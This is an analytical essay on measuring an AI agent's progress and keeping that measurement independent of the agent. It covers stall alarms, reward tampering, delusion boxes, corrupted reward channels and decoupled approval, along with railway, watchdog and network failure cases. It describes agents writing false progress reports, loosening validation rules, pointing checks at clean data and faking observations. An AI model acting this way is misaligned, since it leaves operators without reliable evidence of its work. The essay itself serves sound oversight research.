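Harland and colleagues measure accomplishment by averaging, with optional weights, how far each desired effect has moved from its starting value to its target value. The figure stayed at 75 percent while the rover changed its mind about the drill. This measure equals Ma and colleagues' Φ if every effect is either true or false, all are false at the start, and the weights are equal. Ma and colleagues get the values by running checks on the environment, whereas the rover uses its own beliefs, which Harland and colleagues assume are generally true. The rover's figure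 therefore satisfies the goal claim but not the independence claim.

A goal can also grow while the agent works on it. The rover begins with two places that might hold important targets, the rock and the canyon. After measuring the rock, it estimates that it has completed 50 percent of its targets. It then surveys the canyon and finds four targets there, so the estimate drops to one of five, or 20 percent. A monitor that subtracts one reading from the next would report a goal-delta of −0.3 for a successful survey. The monitor can avoid this by recalculating the old reading against the new list, which gives one of five both before and after the survey and a goal-delta of zero.

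Some goals are never finished. The rover must keep its battery above 30 percent whenever it is away from base, which Harland and colleagues call a maintenance goal, in contrast to an achievement goal such as measuring a rock. They measure its completeness in two ways. One is how close the goal is to becoming irrelevant, for instance because no targets remain. The other applies only after a breach, and is how far the rover has got in restoring the condition. An agent that keeps a website running may hold Φ at 1 for a month, with a goal-delta of zero throughout. This is what its owner wants, so monitoring such a goal means watching for a fall in Φ.

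### Labelling each step

Many tasks have no ready-made checks for their intermediate states, but people can label the steps instead. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. It divided 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which the agent must complete in order. For every step of a recorded run, an annotator noted which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step advanced it and whether the step completed it.

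The guidelines define progress as an observable change of state and explicitly exclude mere attempts. Clicking the New Slide button counts if a slide appears. By this rule, the database agent's four hundred refused saves contain no progress. Checking one's own work generally doesn't count either, but it may if it reveals that the previous approach was wrong or uncovers a problem that changes the next action. So the step in which a luckier agent discovers the missing country code could be labeled progress, although Φ is still 0. This exception makes the rule less harsh than a pure state measure, but it requires someone to judge which discoveries matter.

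People can make that judgement fairly consistently. Two annotators working separately had a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.869 on progress and 0.940 on completion. Language models were much worse at judging progress than completion. The best model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 94.3 against 97.6 for humans on completed subgoals, but 74.7 against 94.1 on progress. Wang and colleagues mention a step that adds a feature to code but also introduces a bug, which a reasonable judge could label either way. The model judge receives the agent's reasoning along with the screenshots, so its judgement isn't based on state alone.

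This is a reason for anyone without human annotators to split a task into many small subgoals and ask only whether each is complete. Φ then changes in small steps, and model judges don't have to answer the question they are worst at.

### Bits and target sets

Two definitions from the theory of optimization measure movement toward a goal without any list of checks. In a 2008 essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed ranking all possible outcomes by preference and asking what share of them are at least as good as the one that occurred. The smaller the share, the harder the outcome was to hit. Taking the logarithm expresses this in bits:

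$$\text{bits}(x) = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as } x}$$

Ten records, each either valid or faulty, have 1,024 possible outcomes. Suppose the company cares only about the number of valid records. All ten are valid in 1 outcome, which gives 10 bits. At least nine are valid in 11 outcomes, which gives about 6.5 bits, and at least five are valid in 638, which gives about 0.7 bits. Φ gives each repair the same credit, but in this measure the first five repairs add about 0.7 bits in total and the last one adds about 3.5.

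This measure usefully rewards the agent for results that are unlikely to happen by accident. But the figures depend on treating all 1,024 outcomes as equally likely, and a randomly typed postcode would match its city far less than half the time. If the chance were one in a thousand per record, matching all ten would score about 100 bits. Someone has to choose the baseline, and for most tasks given to agents nobody knows how to choose it well. The measure is hardly usable live, but it does explain why the last check is often worth more than the tenth of Φ it adds.

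Alex Flint's *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move into a set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even when something disturbs it on the way. This suggests a pass-or-fail test in which an evaluator corrupts one of the repaired records and sees whether the agent repairs it again. If it does, it is steering toward valid records. If it doesn't, it may only have been carrying out a fixed list of edits. The test also exposes a crashed agent whose records a colleague has been repairing by hand, because a record corrupted after the colleague has gone home will stay corrupted. It is better to run the test on a copy of the database.

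### The stall rule

A monitor still needs a rule that turns readings of Φ into an alarm. Choose a smallest rise that counts, ε, and a window $W$, and raise an alarm if Φ has not risen by ε within $W$. "Risen" should mean risen above its previous best, or the agent that spoils and repairs record A will reset the clock every time. With $M(t)$ as the highest value Φ has reached by time $t$, the rule is to raise an alarm when

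$$M(t) - M(t-W) < \varepsilon$$

In the six-step example, Φ first reaches 0.4 at step 3. With a window of three steps and ε = 0.2, the alarm goes off at step 6, even though Φ rose at step 5. The alarm will also go off when an agent has good reason to undo earlier gains before making new ones.

While the alarm stays silent, the rule partly restores Turing's guarantee. If $M$ rises by at least ε in every window, then $1 - M$ acts like a ranking function that falls every window instead of every step, so it must reach zero. With ε = 0.1 and a window of thirty minutes, the database agent either passes all ten checks or triggers an alarm within five hours, even if the database never accepts a save.

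ε is easy to choose for a measure made of checks, because Φ moves in steps of $1/K$. With ten records, any ε up to 0.1 means "at least one more record". If Φ comes from a noisy reading, such as a program's measured speed, ε has to be larger than the noise.

$W$ may be a length of time or an amount of usage, such as 50,000 tokens. A time window keeps running while the agent waits for a person's approval or a slow download, which causes false alarms. A usage window ignores waiting, but it also misses crashes, because a crashed agent uses no tokens. An operator who chooses a usage window therefore also needs a heartbeat to detect crashes.

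A longer window $W$ lets a stuck agent waste more time before anyone notices, but a shorter one interrupts more agents that were about to succeed, like the one that finds the missing country code only after fifty minutes. Suppose that of 100 runs, 20 are stuck for good, and that each wasted minute costs a dollar. Of the 80 healthy runs, 8 go more than thirty minutes without a rise and 1 goes more than an hour. If interrupting a healthy run costs 50 dollars, a thirty-minute window loses 20 × 30 + 8 × 50 = 1,000 dollars, and a sixty-minute window loses 20 × 60 + 1 × 50 = 1,250. If interrupting one costs 200 dollars, the losses are 2,200 and 1,400 dollars, so the longer window is better.

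The numbers in that sum are invented, and in practice an operator has to estimate them from earlier runs. Wang and colleagues' data show how much they can vary. In the human-labelled runs, agents averaged 6.2 steps on subgoals they completed and 18.7 on those they advanced but never finished. A window based on these averages would not suit every model, because GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.9 steps per completed subgoal and MiniMax M3, a weaker model, averaged 21.2. A twenty-step window that is generous for GPT-5.6 Sol would interrupt much of MiniMax M3's successful work. Averages also hide the long gaps that matter most here. Claude Opus 5 once spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal, making no progress, in a run where it completed every subgoal. Wang and colleagues use that run as an example of inefficiency.

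A forty-step window would have correctly flagged the agent in that run as stalled, but ending the run might still have been a mistake. A window that only prompts a person to check the agent can therefore be much shorter than one that shuts the agent down.

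## What makes a measurement independent of the agent

The causal condition for an independent measurement is that the agent's actions affect the signal only through the goal state. The scheduled job that applies the validation rule to the live database meets this condition. It uses credentials the agent lacks to read the ten records and report a number. Because the number can't be changed directly, the agent can raise it only by editing the records.

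A self-report fails the condition because the agent's message is itself the signal. The agent can turn the signal positive by writing "most records corrected" without changing any records.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, used diagrams of this kind to study when a learning system gains by interfering with its own reward. An arrow stands for a possible causal influence, so X can affect Y only if a chain of arrows leads from X to Y, and even then it may not. An accurate diagram can therefore rule out interference by an agent, but it cannot prove that interference will happen.

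An agent can interfere with the program that computes the reward or with the information that program receives. The database agent could do the first by loosening the validation rule until any postcode passes. It could do the second by leaving the rule alone and pointing the scheduled job at a table of ten clean records.

Neither description fits an agent that enters a postcode and city that match each other but are at the wrong end of the country. The record passes the rule, but the customer's letters go to the wrong place. This meets the causal condition if the middle box is labelled "records that pass the rule", but violates it if the label is "records with the customer's real address", because the action then changed the number without advancing the goal.

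### Why real systems only come close

Removing the direct arrow takes a lot of engineering. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit a sign-up website while a simulator computed how many users would sign up. They put the agent and the simulator in separate containers, on two networks with no route between them, and kept the sign-up counts in the simulator's container. Before each run, a trusted host machine fetched a secret string from the simulator to show that its server was up. The run could start only if the agent's side then could not fetch the same string, even with the exact address, or read the stored counts. In every cycle, software also searched the agent's output and files for the string and never found it.

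The agent and the simulator still shared the folder with the deployed website, which the simulator could read but not change. This link was necessary because the signal could reflect the goal state only through that folder. But the simulator used only a few properties of the site: whether the page had a call-to-action button, how large it was, how many steps the sign-up took and how long the text was. An agent could therefore raise the count by trimming the text, whether or not real people would find the site more persuasive.

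Information can also flow from the signal back to the agent. *VeriEvolve* (2026) describes a system that improves agents' workflows together with the evaluators that score them. The system calls an external verifier only when a result can no longer change, and it does not use the verdict to rank, repair or stop anything during a run. Between runs, however, the verdicts help to decide which evaluators advance and which wrongly accepted results the next stage works on. To advance, an evaluator must agree with the verifier at least 85 percent of the time on a set of challenge cases. *VeriEvolve* discloses these uses, and they are limited, but through them the system could gradually come to fit the verifier instead of the task.

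*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that a program an agent started may keep running after the agent is stopped. The paper's independent verifier therefore checks for running processes and pending tasks, and confirms that the agent's access permissions are gone. The agents under evaluation must not be able to change the verifier's criteria or records, and any relevant configuration change requires a new check. For example, a measurement job that was independent in March is no longer independent if someone gives the agent wider credentials in April.

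### Who measures, what they read and who can alter it

People may call a check "independent" because someone other than the agent performs it, because it uses evidence other than the agent's account, or because the agent cannot alter the evidence used. Common checks differ in which of these conditions they meet.

| Arrangement | Who takes the measurement | What it reads | Who can alter what it reads |
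|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The agent | Its own context | The agent |
| Same model, fresh context | A second copy of the model | Usually the agent's output | The agent |
| Another model reading the transcript | A different model | The agent's messages and the logged tool results | The agent, except for results that other software logs |
| Tests the agent wrote | The software that runs them | The work, through questions the agent chose | The agent, which controls both the work and the questions |
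| Tests the agent cannot see | A separate process | The work | The agent, but only by changing the work |
| External ledger, such as a bank's record of payments | An outside party | Events outside the agent's system | The outside party, and anyone who can cause an entry |

A second copy of the model with a fresh context helps somewhat, because it doesn't have the chain of reasoning that led the agent to its mistake. But it has the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. It may also favour text like its own. Park and Choi cite work by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that the better a language model recognised its own writing, the more strongly it preferred that writing.

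Even well-written tests share the misunderstandings of the agent that wrote them. If the database agent believes that a valid record needs only a matching city and postcode, its tests will not check for a country code. An agent can influence even a ledger to some extent, for example by visiting a website to raise the visit count in its analytics.

A judge that reads only the transcript can still do well when the transcript contains the evidence. Park and Choi report that on the coding benchmark EvilGenie, a model judge was highly effective at catching agents that cheated, and hidden tests added little. They reconcile this with their own argument by limiting that argument to goals whose success shows only in the outside world. That limit seems fair, and such goals include a lot of ordinary programming work.

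A judge can also look beyond the transcript. The evaluator in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) is a model that assesses agents operating a computer through its screen. It starts once the agent has finished, and it can open saved files and inspect the original workspace with its own tools. If the task was to export a document as a PDF, it confirms that the PDF exists and compares its contents with the source. It must also give evidence for each judgement and state its uncertainty. This is close to an outside measurement, although the choice of what to inspect still depends on a model.

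Park and Choi set three conditions for a reading that no agent can fake: the agent cannot write to it, a separate process produces it, and nobody could verify it from the transcript alone. The last condition seems unnecessary for independence. When a separate process compiles an agent's code, someone reading the code in the transcript might predict the result, but the agent can change the result only by changing the code. The condition instead identifies the tasks where a judge reading only the transcript has the least evidence, and where an outside reading is therefore most useful.

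### How much one reading should change an operator's mind

Suppose an agent makes progress in 40 percent of its steps. After a step that brings progress, it reports progress 95 percent of the time. After a step that brings none, it reports progress 85 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a positive report raises the chance of progress from 0.4 to

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.95}{0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.85} = \frac{0.38}{0.89} \approx 0.43$$

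Now suppose an outside check is positive after 90 percent of good steps and 10 percent of bad ones. A positive result raises the chance to

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.90}{0.4 \times 0.90 + 0.6 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.36}{0.42} \approx 0.86$$

The self-report misses fewer good steps than the outside check does, but when it indicates progress, that is almost no evidence that the step was good. The strength of this evidence depends on how often a measure indicates progress after good steps, divided by how often it does so after other steps. This ratio is about 1.1 for the self-report and 9 for the outside check. An agent that reports progress after every step, as the one in Park and Choi's experiment did, has a ratio of exactly 1, so its reports give no information about whether a step was good.

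The same agent's reports of no progress are more useful than its reports of progress. It reports no progress after 5 percent of good steps and 15 percent of bad ones, so such a report lowers the chance that the step was good from 0.4 to 0.18. An operator can sensibly act on the agent's reports that it is stuck while discounting its reports of good progress.

Asking an agent repeatedly about the same step doesn't help much, because an agent that misreads the situation once will probably misread it every time. Ten positive reports would raise the chance to about 0.67 if their errors had separate causes, but if the errors share a cause, ten reports are worth little more than one. The same applies to reports from ten copies of one model.

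Bayes' rule has no term for whether a measurement is independent of the agent. An agent whose reports were positive after 90 percent of good steps and 10 percent of bad ones would be exactly as informative as the outside check. An agent might also give calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 70 percent of the steps it rates at 70 percent bring progress. Its reports could then be very useful, and using them could take less work than building a separate check. A measurement can also be independent of the agent and uninformative. For example, a scheduled job that counts the records it can open, instead of the valid ones, might give ten out of ten before and after every step. The agent has no influence over this count, but its likelihood ratio is 1, so it provides no evidence about progress.

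Independence protects the stability of the rates, which an operator has to estimate from past runs and assume still hold. If training or selection favours agents that report progress, the 85 percent can rise to 95, and the reports lose the little information they carried. An agent cannot shift the outside check's rates in this way if the causal condition holds. Independence removes this source of error, but someone still has to estimate the rates.

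### Checking at the end that matters

Network engineers faced a similar choice of where to put a check. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) considers a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The disk at A may return bad data. Software at either end may make a mistake while copying, a processor may have a momentary fault, the network may lose or alter a packet, and either computer may crash partway through.

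Saltzer and colleagues recommend a check at the end of the transfer instead of reinforcing every stage. After B has written the file, the transfer program reads it back from B's disk, calculates a checksum (a short number that almost always changes if the contents do), and sends it to A for comparison with the original's checksum. The transfer counts as complete only if the two match. This comparison covers all the threats, including any the designer forgot. The designer needs it even if the network guarantees perfect delivery, because that guarantee removes only one of the threats.

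"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network at MIT that computed a checksum on each hop between gateways, the computers that join local networks. Nothing protected the data while it sat inside a gateway, but programmers took the checksums to mean that transmission was reliable. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The source files of an operating system passed through it repeatedly, and some were corrupted even though the checksums on the hops were correct. Their owners had to compare the files by hand with old listings.

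The early computer network ARPANET is a similar case. It returned an acknowledgement whenever it delivered a message to the target computer, but this was of little use to application programs because it didn't show whether the target had acted on the message. Only the target application could report that, by returning what Saltzer and colleagues describe as an "I did it" or "I didn't".

That acknowledgement is a self-report. In the file transfer, too, the program that checks the copy is the one that made it. The end-to-end argument therefore supports the goal claim but gives little support to the independence claim. Saltzer and colleagues were guarding against accidents such as a faulty gateway, not against a component that could benefit from a false "I did it".

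They also defend intermediate checks as a way to save time. Suppose a network drops one message in a hundred, at random, and the program resends the whole file whenever the final check fails. A file of 100 messages arrives whole 37 percent of the time, so it takes about three attempts. A file of 1,000 messages would take about 23,000 attempts. Resending only the lost messages makes the longer transfer practical, but the final check is still necessary. The same reasoning justifies letting an agent run its own tests as it works, even when an operator won't accept them as proof.

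### Agents that control what they see

An agent that chooses actions to maximise a signal may find a flaw in a check even if accidents would rarely expose it. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes the extreme case, a hypothetical "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. At each step, the agent acts on the world and gives the box a program $d$. If the world sends the observation $o^e$, the agent sees $d(o^e)$.

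They ask which agents would use the box. An agent that maximises reward would set the box to show a constant reward of 1, the maximum. Let $P$ be the agent's confidence that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects from honest work if it does. Using the box is worth more than $P$. Not using it is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay full reward. So the agent turns to the box at the latest when

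$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

This happens by the time the agent is 67 percent sure if honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, and by the time it is 91 percent sure if the average is 0.9.

An agent given a goal instead of a reward has the same problem, because Ring and Orseau define the goal by what the agent observes. The agent fakes the right observations when that is quicker than bringing them about in the world. An agent that seeks to predict its inputs makes them predictable. Of the four kinds of agent they consider, only the one that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because observations it fakes teach it nothing about the world.

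These are informal arguments about idealised agents that no computer could run, so they are little help in estimating how often a real agent would do such a thing. They do show that a monitor should have its own connection to the world, because a monitor that reads the agent's observations receives the box's output. This can matter even when the agent isn't scheming, as it did in the copy run because of a wrong setting.

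In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed defining an agent's utility on its model of the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that knows a delusion box is producing the numbers would then have no reason to value them. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one faces simpler dangers, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. The Mars rover that measures its progress by its own beliefs also needs an accurate model, so an operator who doubts the model needs another source of evidence about progress.

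### A signal that may be wrong anywhere

Another source helps only under certain conditions, which Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues worked out in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In their example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields full reward. In their model, every state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and the agent observes $\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$, where the corruption $C_s$ may differ from state to state. In the shower, $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1.

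They first prove an impossibility result. If any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every world has a mirror world in which the true reward of each state is 1 minus the original, and the corruption differs so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. The agent then behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards over $t$ steps in the two worlds add up to $t$. So no strategy can cut the worst-case regret (the true reward lost compared with an agent that knew the truth) below half that of the worst strategy. This is the same argument as the one about the live run and the copy run, with the learning agent in the monitor's position.

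The learner can still fail under milder assumptions. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues assume that some states are safe from corruption, the number of corrupt states is limited, every state is reachable and high rewards are common. In some such worlds, an agent that knows rewards may be corrupt and tries to maximise the true ones still does almost as badly as possible. This is because it can learn a state's reward only by being in that state. If the reward it observes there is too high, no observation from another state can reveal the error.

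Decoupled feedback removes this restriction by letting the agent learn about one state while it is in another. Suppose there are two rooms, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one room corrupts what the agent observes there. An ordinary learner observes 0 in room A and 1 in room B. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, but they could also be 0 and 0 if B is corrupt, or 1 and 1 if A is. Suppose each room also provides a reading for the other, and the agent gets "A is 0, B is 1" in both. If either reward were different, both rooms would have to be corrupt, so the readings must be right.

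In general, if at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward provided it can observe each one either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states. With more than $2q$ states, the majority is always right. For the database, that means three separate checks if at most one can be wrong, or one check known to be reliable. But three checks that read the same outdated copy can all be wrong at once. If every source errs consistently, the impossibility result applies again.

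In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) turned decoupling into a training method that tolerates some tampering. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor for feedback on the other, and learns only from that feedback.

Suppose the supervisor scores honest work 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives at that step. In ordinary training, the agent gets 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Under decoupled approval, suppose it tampers half the time. The extra 10 is then added equally often to the scores for questions about work and questions about tampering, which raises each average by 5. Work averages 6 and tampering 5, so the true difference of 1 remains and the agent learns to work.

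The proof assumes that tampering changes all answers by the same amount. It would fail if the agent could persuade the supervisor to approve of tampering specifically, and Uesato and colleagues say that many realistic kinds of corruption break this assumption. They ran experiments in a simulated 3D environment built for studying tampering. Agents given standard training tampered, while decoupled agents avoided it and still did their tasks well.

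### Measuring a step with a different policy

Most steps in a long piece of reasoning leave nothing behind that a test could grade. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, measure such a step by its effect on the chance of success. They have a model finish a mathematics problem many times from the point before the step, and many times from the point after it, and compare how often the final answer is right. The model that does the finishing is the prover, $\mu$. The progress of step $a$ taken in state $s$ is

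$$A^{\mu}(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s)$$

where $V^{\mu}(s)$ is the prover's chance of success before the step and $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$ its chance afterwards. This is a goal-delta, with the chance of success as Φ. It would credit the database agent for discovering the missing country code before a single record had changed.

Setlur and colleagues argue that the prover, whose chance of success is measured before and after each step, should not be the model in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning already estimates that model's chances from its final results, so adding them again produces the same update. If the model is weak, it also fails both before and after nearly every step, so the difference is close to zero. A very strong prover is no better, because it succeeds from anywhere, even after a step that only restates the question. When they rewarded models for a strong prover's chance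 of success rather than the change in that chance, the models learned to do nothing but rephrase the question.

A useful prover lies in between. One way to get one is to give the model $K$ attempts and count a success if any is right, which raises the chance of success from $p$ to $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose a good step raises the model's own chance $p$ from 0.05 to 0.20.

| Attempts (K) | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Measured progress |
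|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The experiments show the same pattern as those illustrative figures. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, a prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or thirty-two. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the 27-billion-parameter model itself. Searching for solutions with verifiers trained to predict this kind of progress was over 8 percent more accurate than ranking finished solutions. When Setlur and colleagues used the verifiers in training, accuracy rose by over 6 percent compared with rewards for outcomes alone, and the models needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples.

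Setlur and colleagues want the prover to be a different policy because it separates good steps from bad ones more sharply. This doesn't support the independence claim, since a prover with four attempts is the same model run four times. It has the same blind spots, and nothing about it prevents tampering. The independent part of their method is the comparison of final answers with known solutions. An operator watching one agent would want to know that agent's own chance of success, because a stronger model's ability to finish the job from the same point doesn't show that the agent can.

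Later work has loosened the requirement for a different policy. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that rewarding the change in the chance of success under any policy does not alter which policy is best. The choice of policy for measuring that chance affects only how fast a model learns, as with the potentials of Ng, Harada and Russell. The paper also proves that rewarding the chance itself can lead to a bad policy. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), the prover may be another model or the same model once it has stopped thinking and must give its best answer.

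*Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) goes further and has the acting model rate how much each of its own steps contributed to a finished run, knowing whether the run succeeded. After a warm-up on labels from another model, these ratings improved success at simulated shopping, household tasks and box-pushing puzzles. An agent's own account can therefore contain information about progress. However, the model knew the outcome when it made these ratings, which an agent reporting in the middle of a run does not.

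A separate verifier can become less accurate even if no one alters it. In a toy task in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025), a trained verifier was poor at judging the outputs of a model that had been trained to maximise the verifier's score. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, proposes measuring this loss by scoring the robot's control program before and after training, both with the verifier used in training and with a panel of verifiers not used in training. The panel's gain is then divided by the training verifier's gain. If the training verifier's score rises from 0.50 to 0.80 and the panel's from 0.50 to 0.62, the panel confirms 40 percent of the gain. A company that chooses its next database agent by the scheduled job's count is also optimising against that job, even though no agent can alter it, and would need a second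 measurement that it did not use to make the choice.

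## Monitors that watched activity and missed failure

A scheduled count of valid records takes some work to set up. Most monitors check something easier to measure, such as whether a foot is on a pedal, a regular signal is arriving or a log file is growing. Engineers and accident investigators have described failures that such monitors missed, many of which happened long before language models were given tasks.

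### The pedal at Waterfall

On the morning of 31 January 2003, a passenger train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, and kept accelerating at full power. About two kilometres later, it entered a 60 km/h curve at roughly 117 km/h and overturned. The driver and six of the 47 passengers died. According to Research Data Australia, a Special Commission of Inquiry determined that the driver had suffered a cardiac arrest and that the weight of his legs then held the train's safety pedal in its set position.

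The pedal was part of a dead-man's system, meant to stop a train when the driver collapses or leaves the controls. The driver had to keep the pedal in a middle position with one or both feet, or hold a handle twisted. Otherwise, the system cut the power and applied the emergency brakes. NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, the official safety investigation report, explains how the weight of a collapsed driver's legs could keep the pedal set. On this train and five others, investigators found that it took 84 to 96 newtons of force to set the pedal, which then stayed set until the force dropped to between 39 and 54 newtons, about the weight of four to six kilograms.

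The investigators also had three police officers of the driver's height and weight pretend to be unconscious in a simulator. If a driver weighed over 110 kg and both feet rested far enough forward, the weight of the legs alone held the pedal in place. The driver at Waterfall weighed about 118 kg. A training instructor had reported the problem in 1988, the year the trains entered service, and in 1991 the manufacturer wrote that it was theoretically possible with a driver over 115 kg.

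The monitor tracked the position of a pedal, which depended on the weight resting on it, whether or not the driver was conscious. Investigators tested the pedal mechanism after the accident and found that it worked correctly, so the daily test before service could hardly have given warning of the actual failure, which was the driver's incapacitation. A flagstick could also hold the pedal in position. Under the driver's desk at the rear of the train, investigators found wear marks that fitted a stick wedged against the pedal, and they found similar marks in all 29 other cars they sampled at random. In eight of those cars, someone had added a gum-like substance, apparently to stop the stick from slipping. Maintenance staff may have left some of the marks.

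A device that compared the train's speed with a safe speed for the track would have caught the failure, whatever was on the pedal. Its threshold would have had to be chosen carefully, because many trains broke the speed limits. Between 24 and 31 January, 77 of the 209 trains on that stretch averaged speeds they could have reached only by breaking a limit, so a brake that came on at every breach would have stopped more than a third of them. The train that crashed might have stayed upright on that curve at up to 110 km/h, so there was some room for a higher threshold.

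The guard rode at the other end of the train and could have judged its speed independently of the driver. Railway Gazette reports that the commissioner concluded the guard should have realised something was wrong and applied the emergency brake. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport, however, guards had no defined duty to monitor the train's speed and no training in it.

A better activity monitor might also have been enough. Some other trains in the state had a vigilance control, which requires the driver to act at intervals. If he doesn't, it shows a light, then sounds a warning, and then brakes. A study for the Special Commission concluded that a type already in service would have slowed this train in time. A vigilance control can detect an unconscious driver because he cannot respond to the warning, but a tired driver can respond without taking in the signals beside the track. Australia's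 transport accident investigator describes a train whose vigilance system did not identify that the driver was fatigued and inattentive to signals (ATSB, 2024).

### Watchdog timers

Computers have a similar device called a watchdog timer, a countdown, usually in hardware, that restarts the machine when it reaches zero. Working software keeps resetting the countdown, so it should run out only when the software has stopped. In Google's Fuchsia operating system, according to the documentation page *Hardware watchdog timers*, the countdown begins just before the kernel (the core of the operating system) takes over. If the kernel locks up completely while starting, the machine restarts without anyone having to notice.

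How much protection a watchdog gives depends on which part of the software resets it. Most processors have a clock that interrupts the running program at fixed intervals to run a short routine. That routine is a convenient place to reset the watchdog because it always runs on time. But it may keep running on time after the main task has failed, in which case the watchdog tests only whether the clock and its routine still work.

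*Toyota's killer firmware*, a trade article, describes this arrangement in the software that controlled the throttle in Toyota cars. According to the article, only a timer routine reset the watchdog, and a single task handled all the fail-safes, so the death of that task could have removed the fail-safes without causing a restart. Whether this ever happened on the road is disputed. At a trial over an accident, an expert witness blamed the death of a critical task. A review in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) rejects his evidence as technically unsound, though its author discloses that several carmakers have since hired the author's company. The design was weak regardless of who is right about the accident.

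A better design gives every task its own flag, which the task raises each time it completes a cycle. The software resets the watchdog only if all the flags are up, and then lowers them again, so one dead task causes a restart. A windowed watchdog, which CentOS defines as a timer that accepts a reset only within a set interval, can also catch a program stuck in a short loop that resets the timer too often. Neither design would detect a task that runs on schedule but calculates the wrong throttle angle. Detecting that error requires a check that compares the throttle with the accelerator pedal.

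### A router that received everything and forwarded nothing

Unlike a dead task, which stops, a computer in receive livelock is fully busy but achieves nothing. Mogul and Ramakrishnan (1997) studied this condition in *Eliminating Receive Livelock in an Interrupt-Driven Kernel*. They tested a router, a computer that forwards packets of data from one network to another. When a packet arrives, the network card interrupts the processor, which leaves its other work, copies the packet into a queue and returns. A lower-priority routine later takes packets from the queue and forwards them. If packets arrive fast enough, the processor spends all its time copying packets and the forwarding routine doesn't run. The queue fills up, and the processor discards each new packet after spending time on it.

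The unmodified router forwarded at most 4,700 packets a second. When it also ran screend, a program that some firewalls use to filter packets, it performed badly once more than 2,000 packets a second arrived. At about 6,000 it forwarded nothing, though its network could deliver nearly 15,000.

At that point, a meter of processor use or of packets received would have shown a very active machine. The number of packets leaving on the other side exposed the failure. Mogul and Ramakrishnan took this number from the router's own counter and checked it with a network analyser on the outgoing line, which gave exactly the same count. The router's count of its own output was therefore reliable, and the outside measurement was useful mainly for establishing that. Here the goal claim matters a great deal and the independence claim matters little, because a packet counter has no incentive to inflate its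 count and cannot misunderstand its task.

In the redesigned system, an interrupt does little more than start a separate thread and keep further interrupts switched off until that thread has caught up. The thread takes a limited number of packets from the card (five, in one configuration), moves each one as far toward the exit as it can, and then lets the outgoing side run. The card drops any excess packets before the processor has spent time on them. Without the limit, output again fell almost to zero under heavy load, because the incoming work never ended and the outgoing side never ran.

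With screend running, the new thread did not help at first, because packets now piled up in the queue in front of the filter. Mogul and Ramakrishnan then made the system stop accepting packets whenever that queue was full. This ended the livelock and raised the highest rate the router could handle without losing packets from under 2,000 to over 2,900 a second. The full queue was a useful signal because it was further along the packets' route, where the useful work had stopped.

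### Gray failures and partial failures

Large cloud services have thousands of machines and software that replaces broken ones, but the software must first detect that a machine is broken. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes what happened on Microsoft's cloud service Azure when the software didn't detect broken machines.

In one kind of Azure incident, a faulty driver cut off the external network of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a customer rents. A program called the compute manager monitored each virtual machine through heartbeats, which a helper program on the same physical host relayed. The helper communicated with the virtual machine over a local channel, so the heartbeats still arrived when the external network failed. The customer's applications couldn't reach anything, but Azure did nothing until the customer complained.

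The compute manager was a separate, remote program, so it was partly independent of the machine it monitored. It failed because it checked the wrong signal, and an activity count would have done better. In one incident that Huang and colleagues plot, the network traffic counters inside the virtual machine dropped shortly after the fault began, but the manager kept rating the machine as healthy except during reboots the user had started. A fall in traffic doesn't prove there is a fault, since a customer may have less to send, but it would have been a good reason to investigate.

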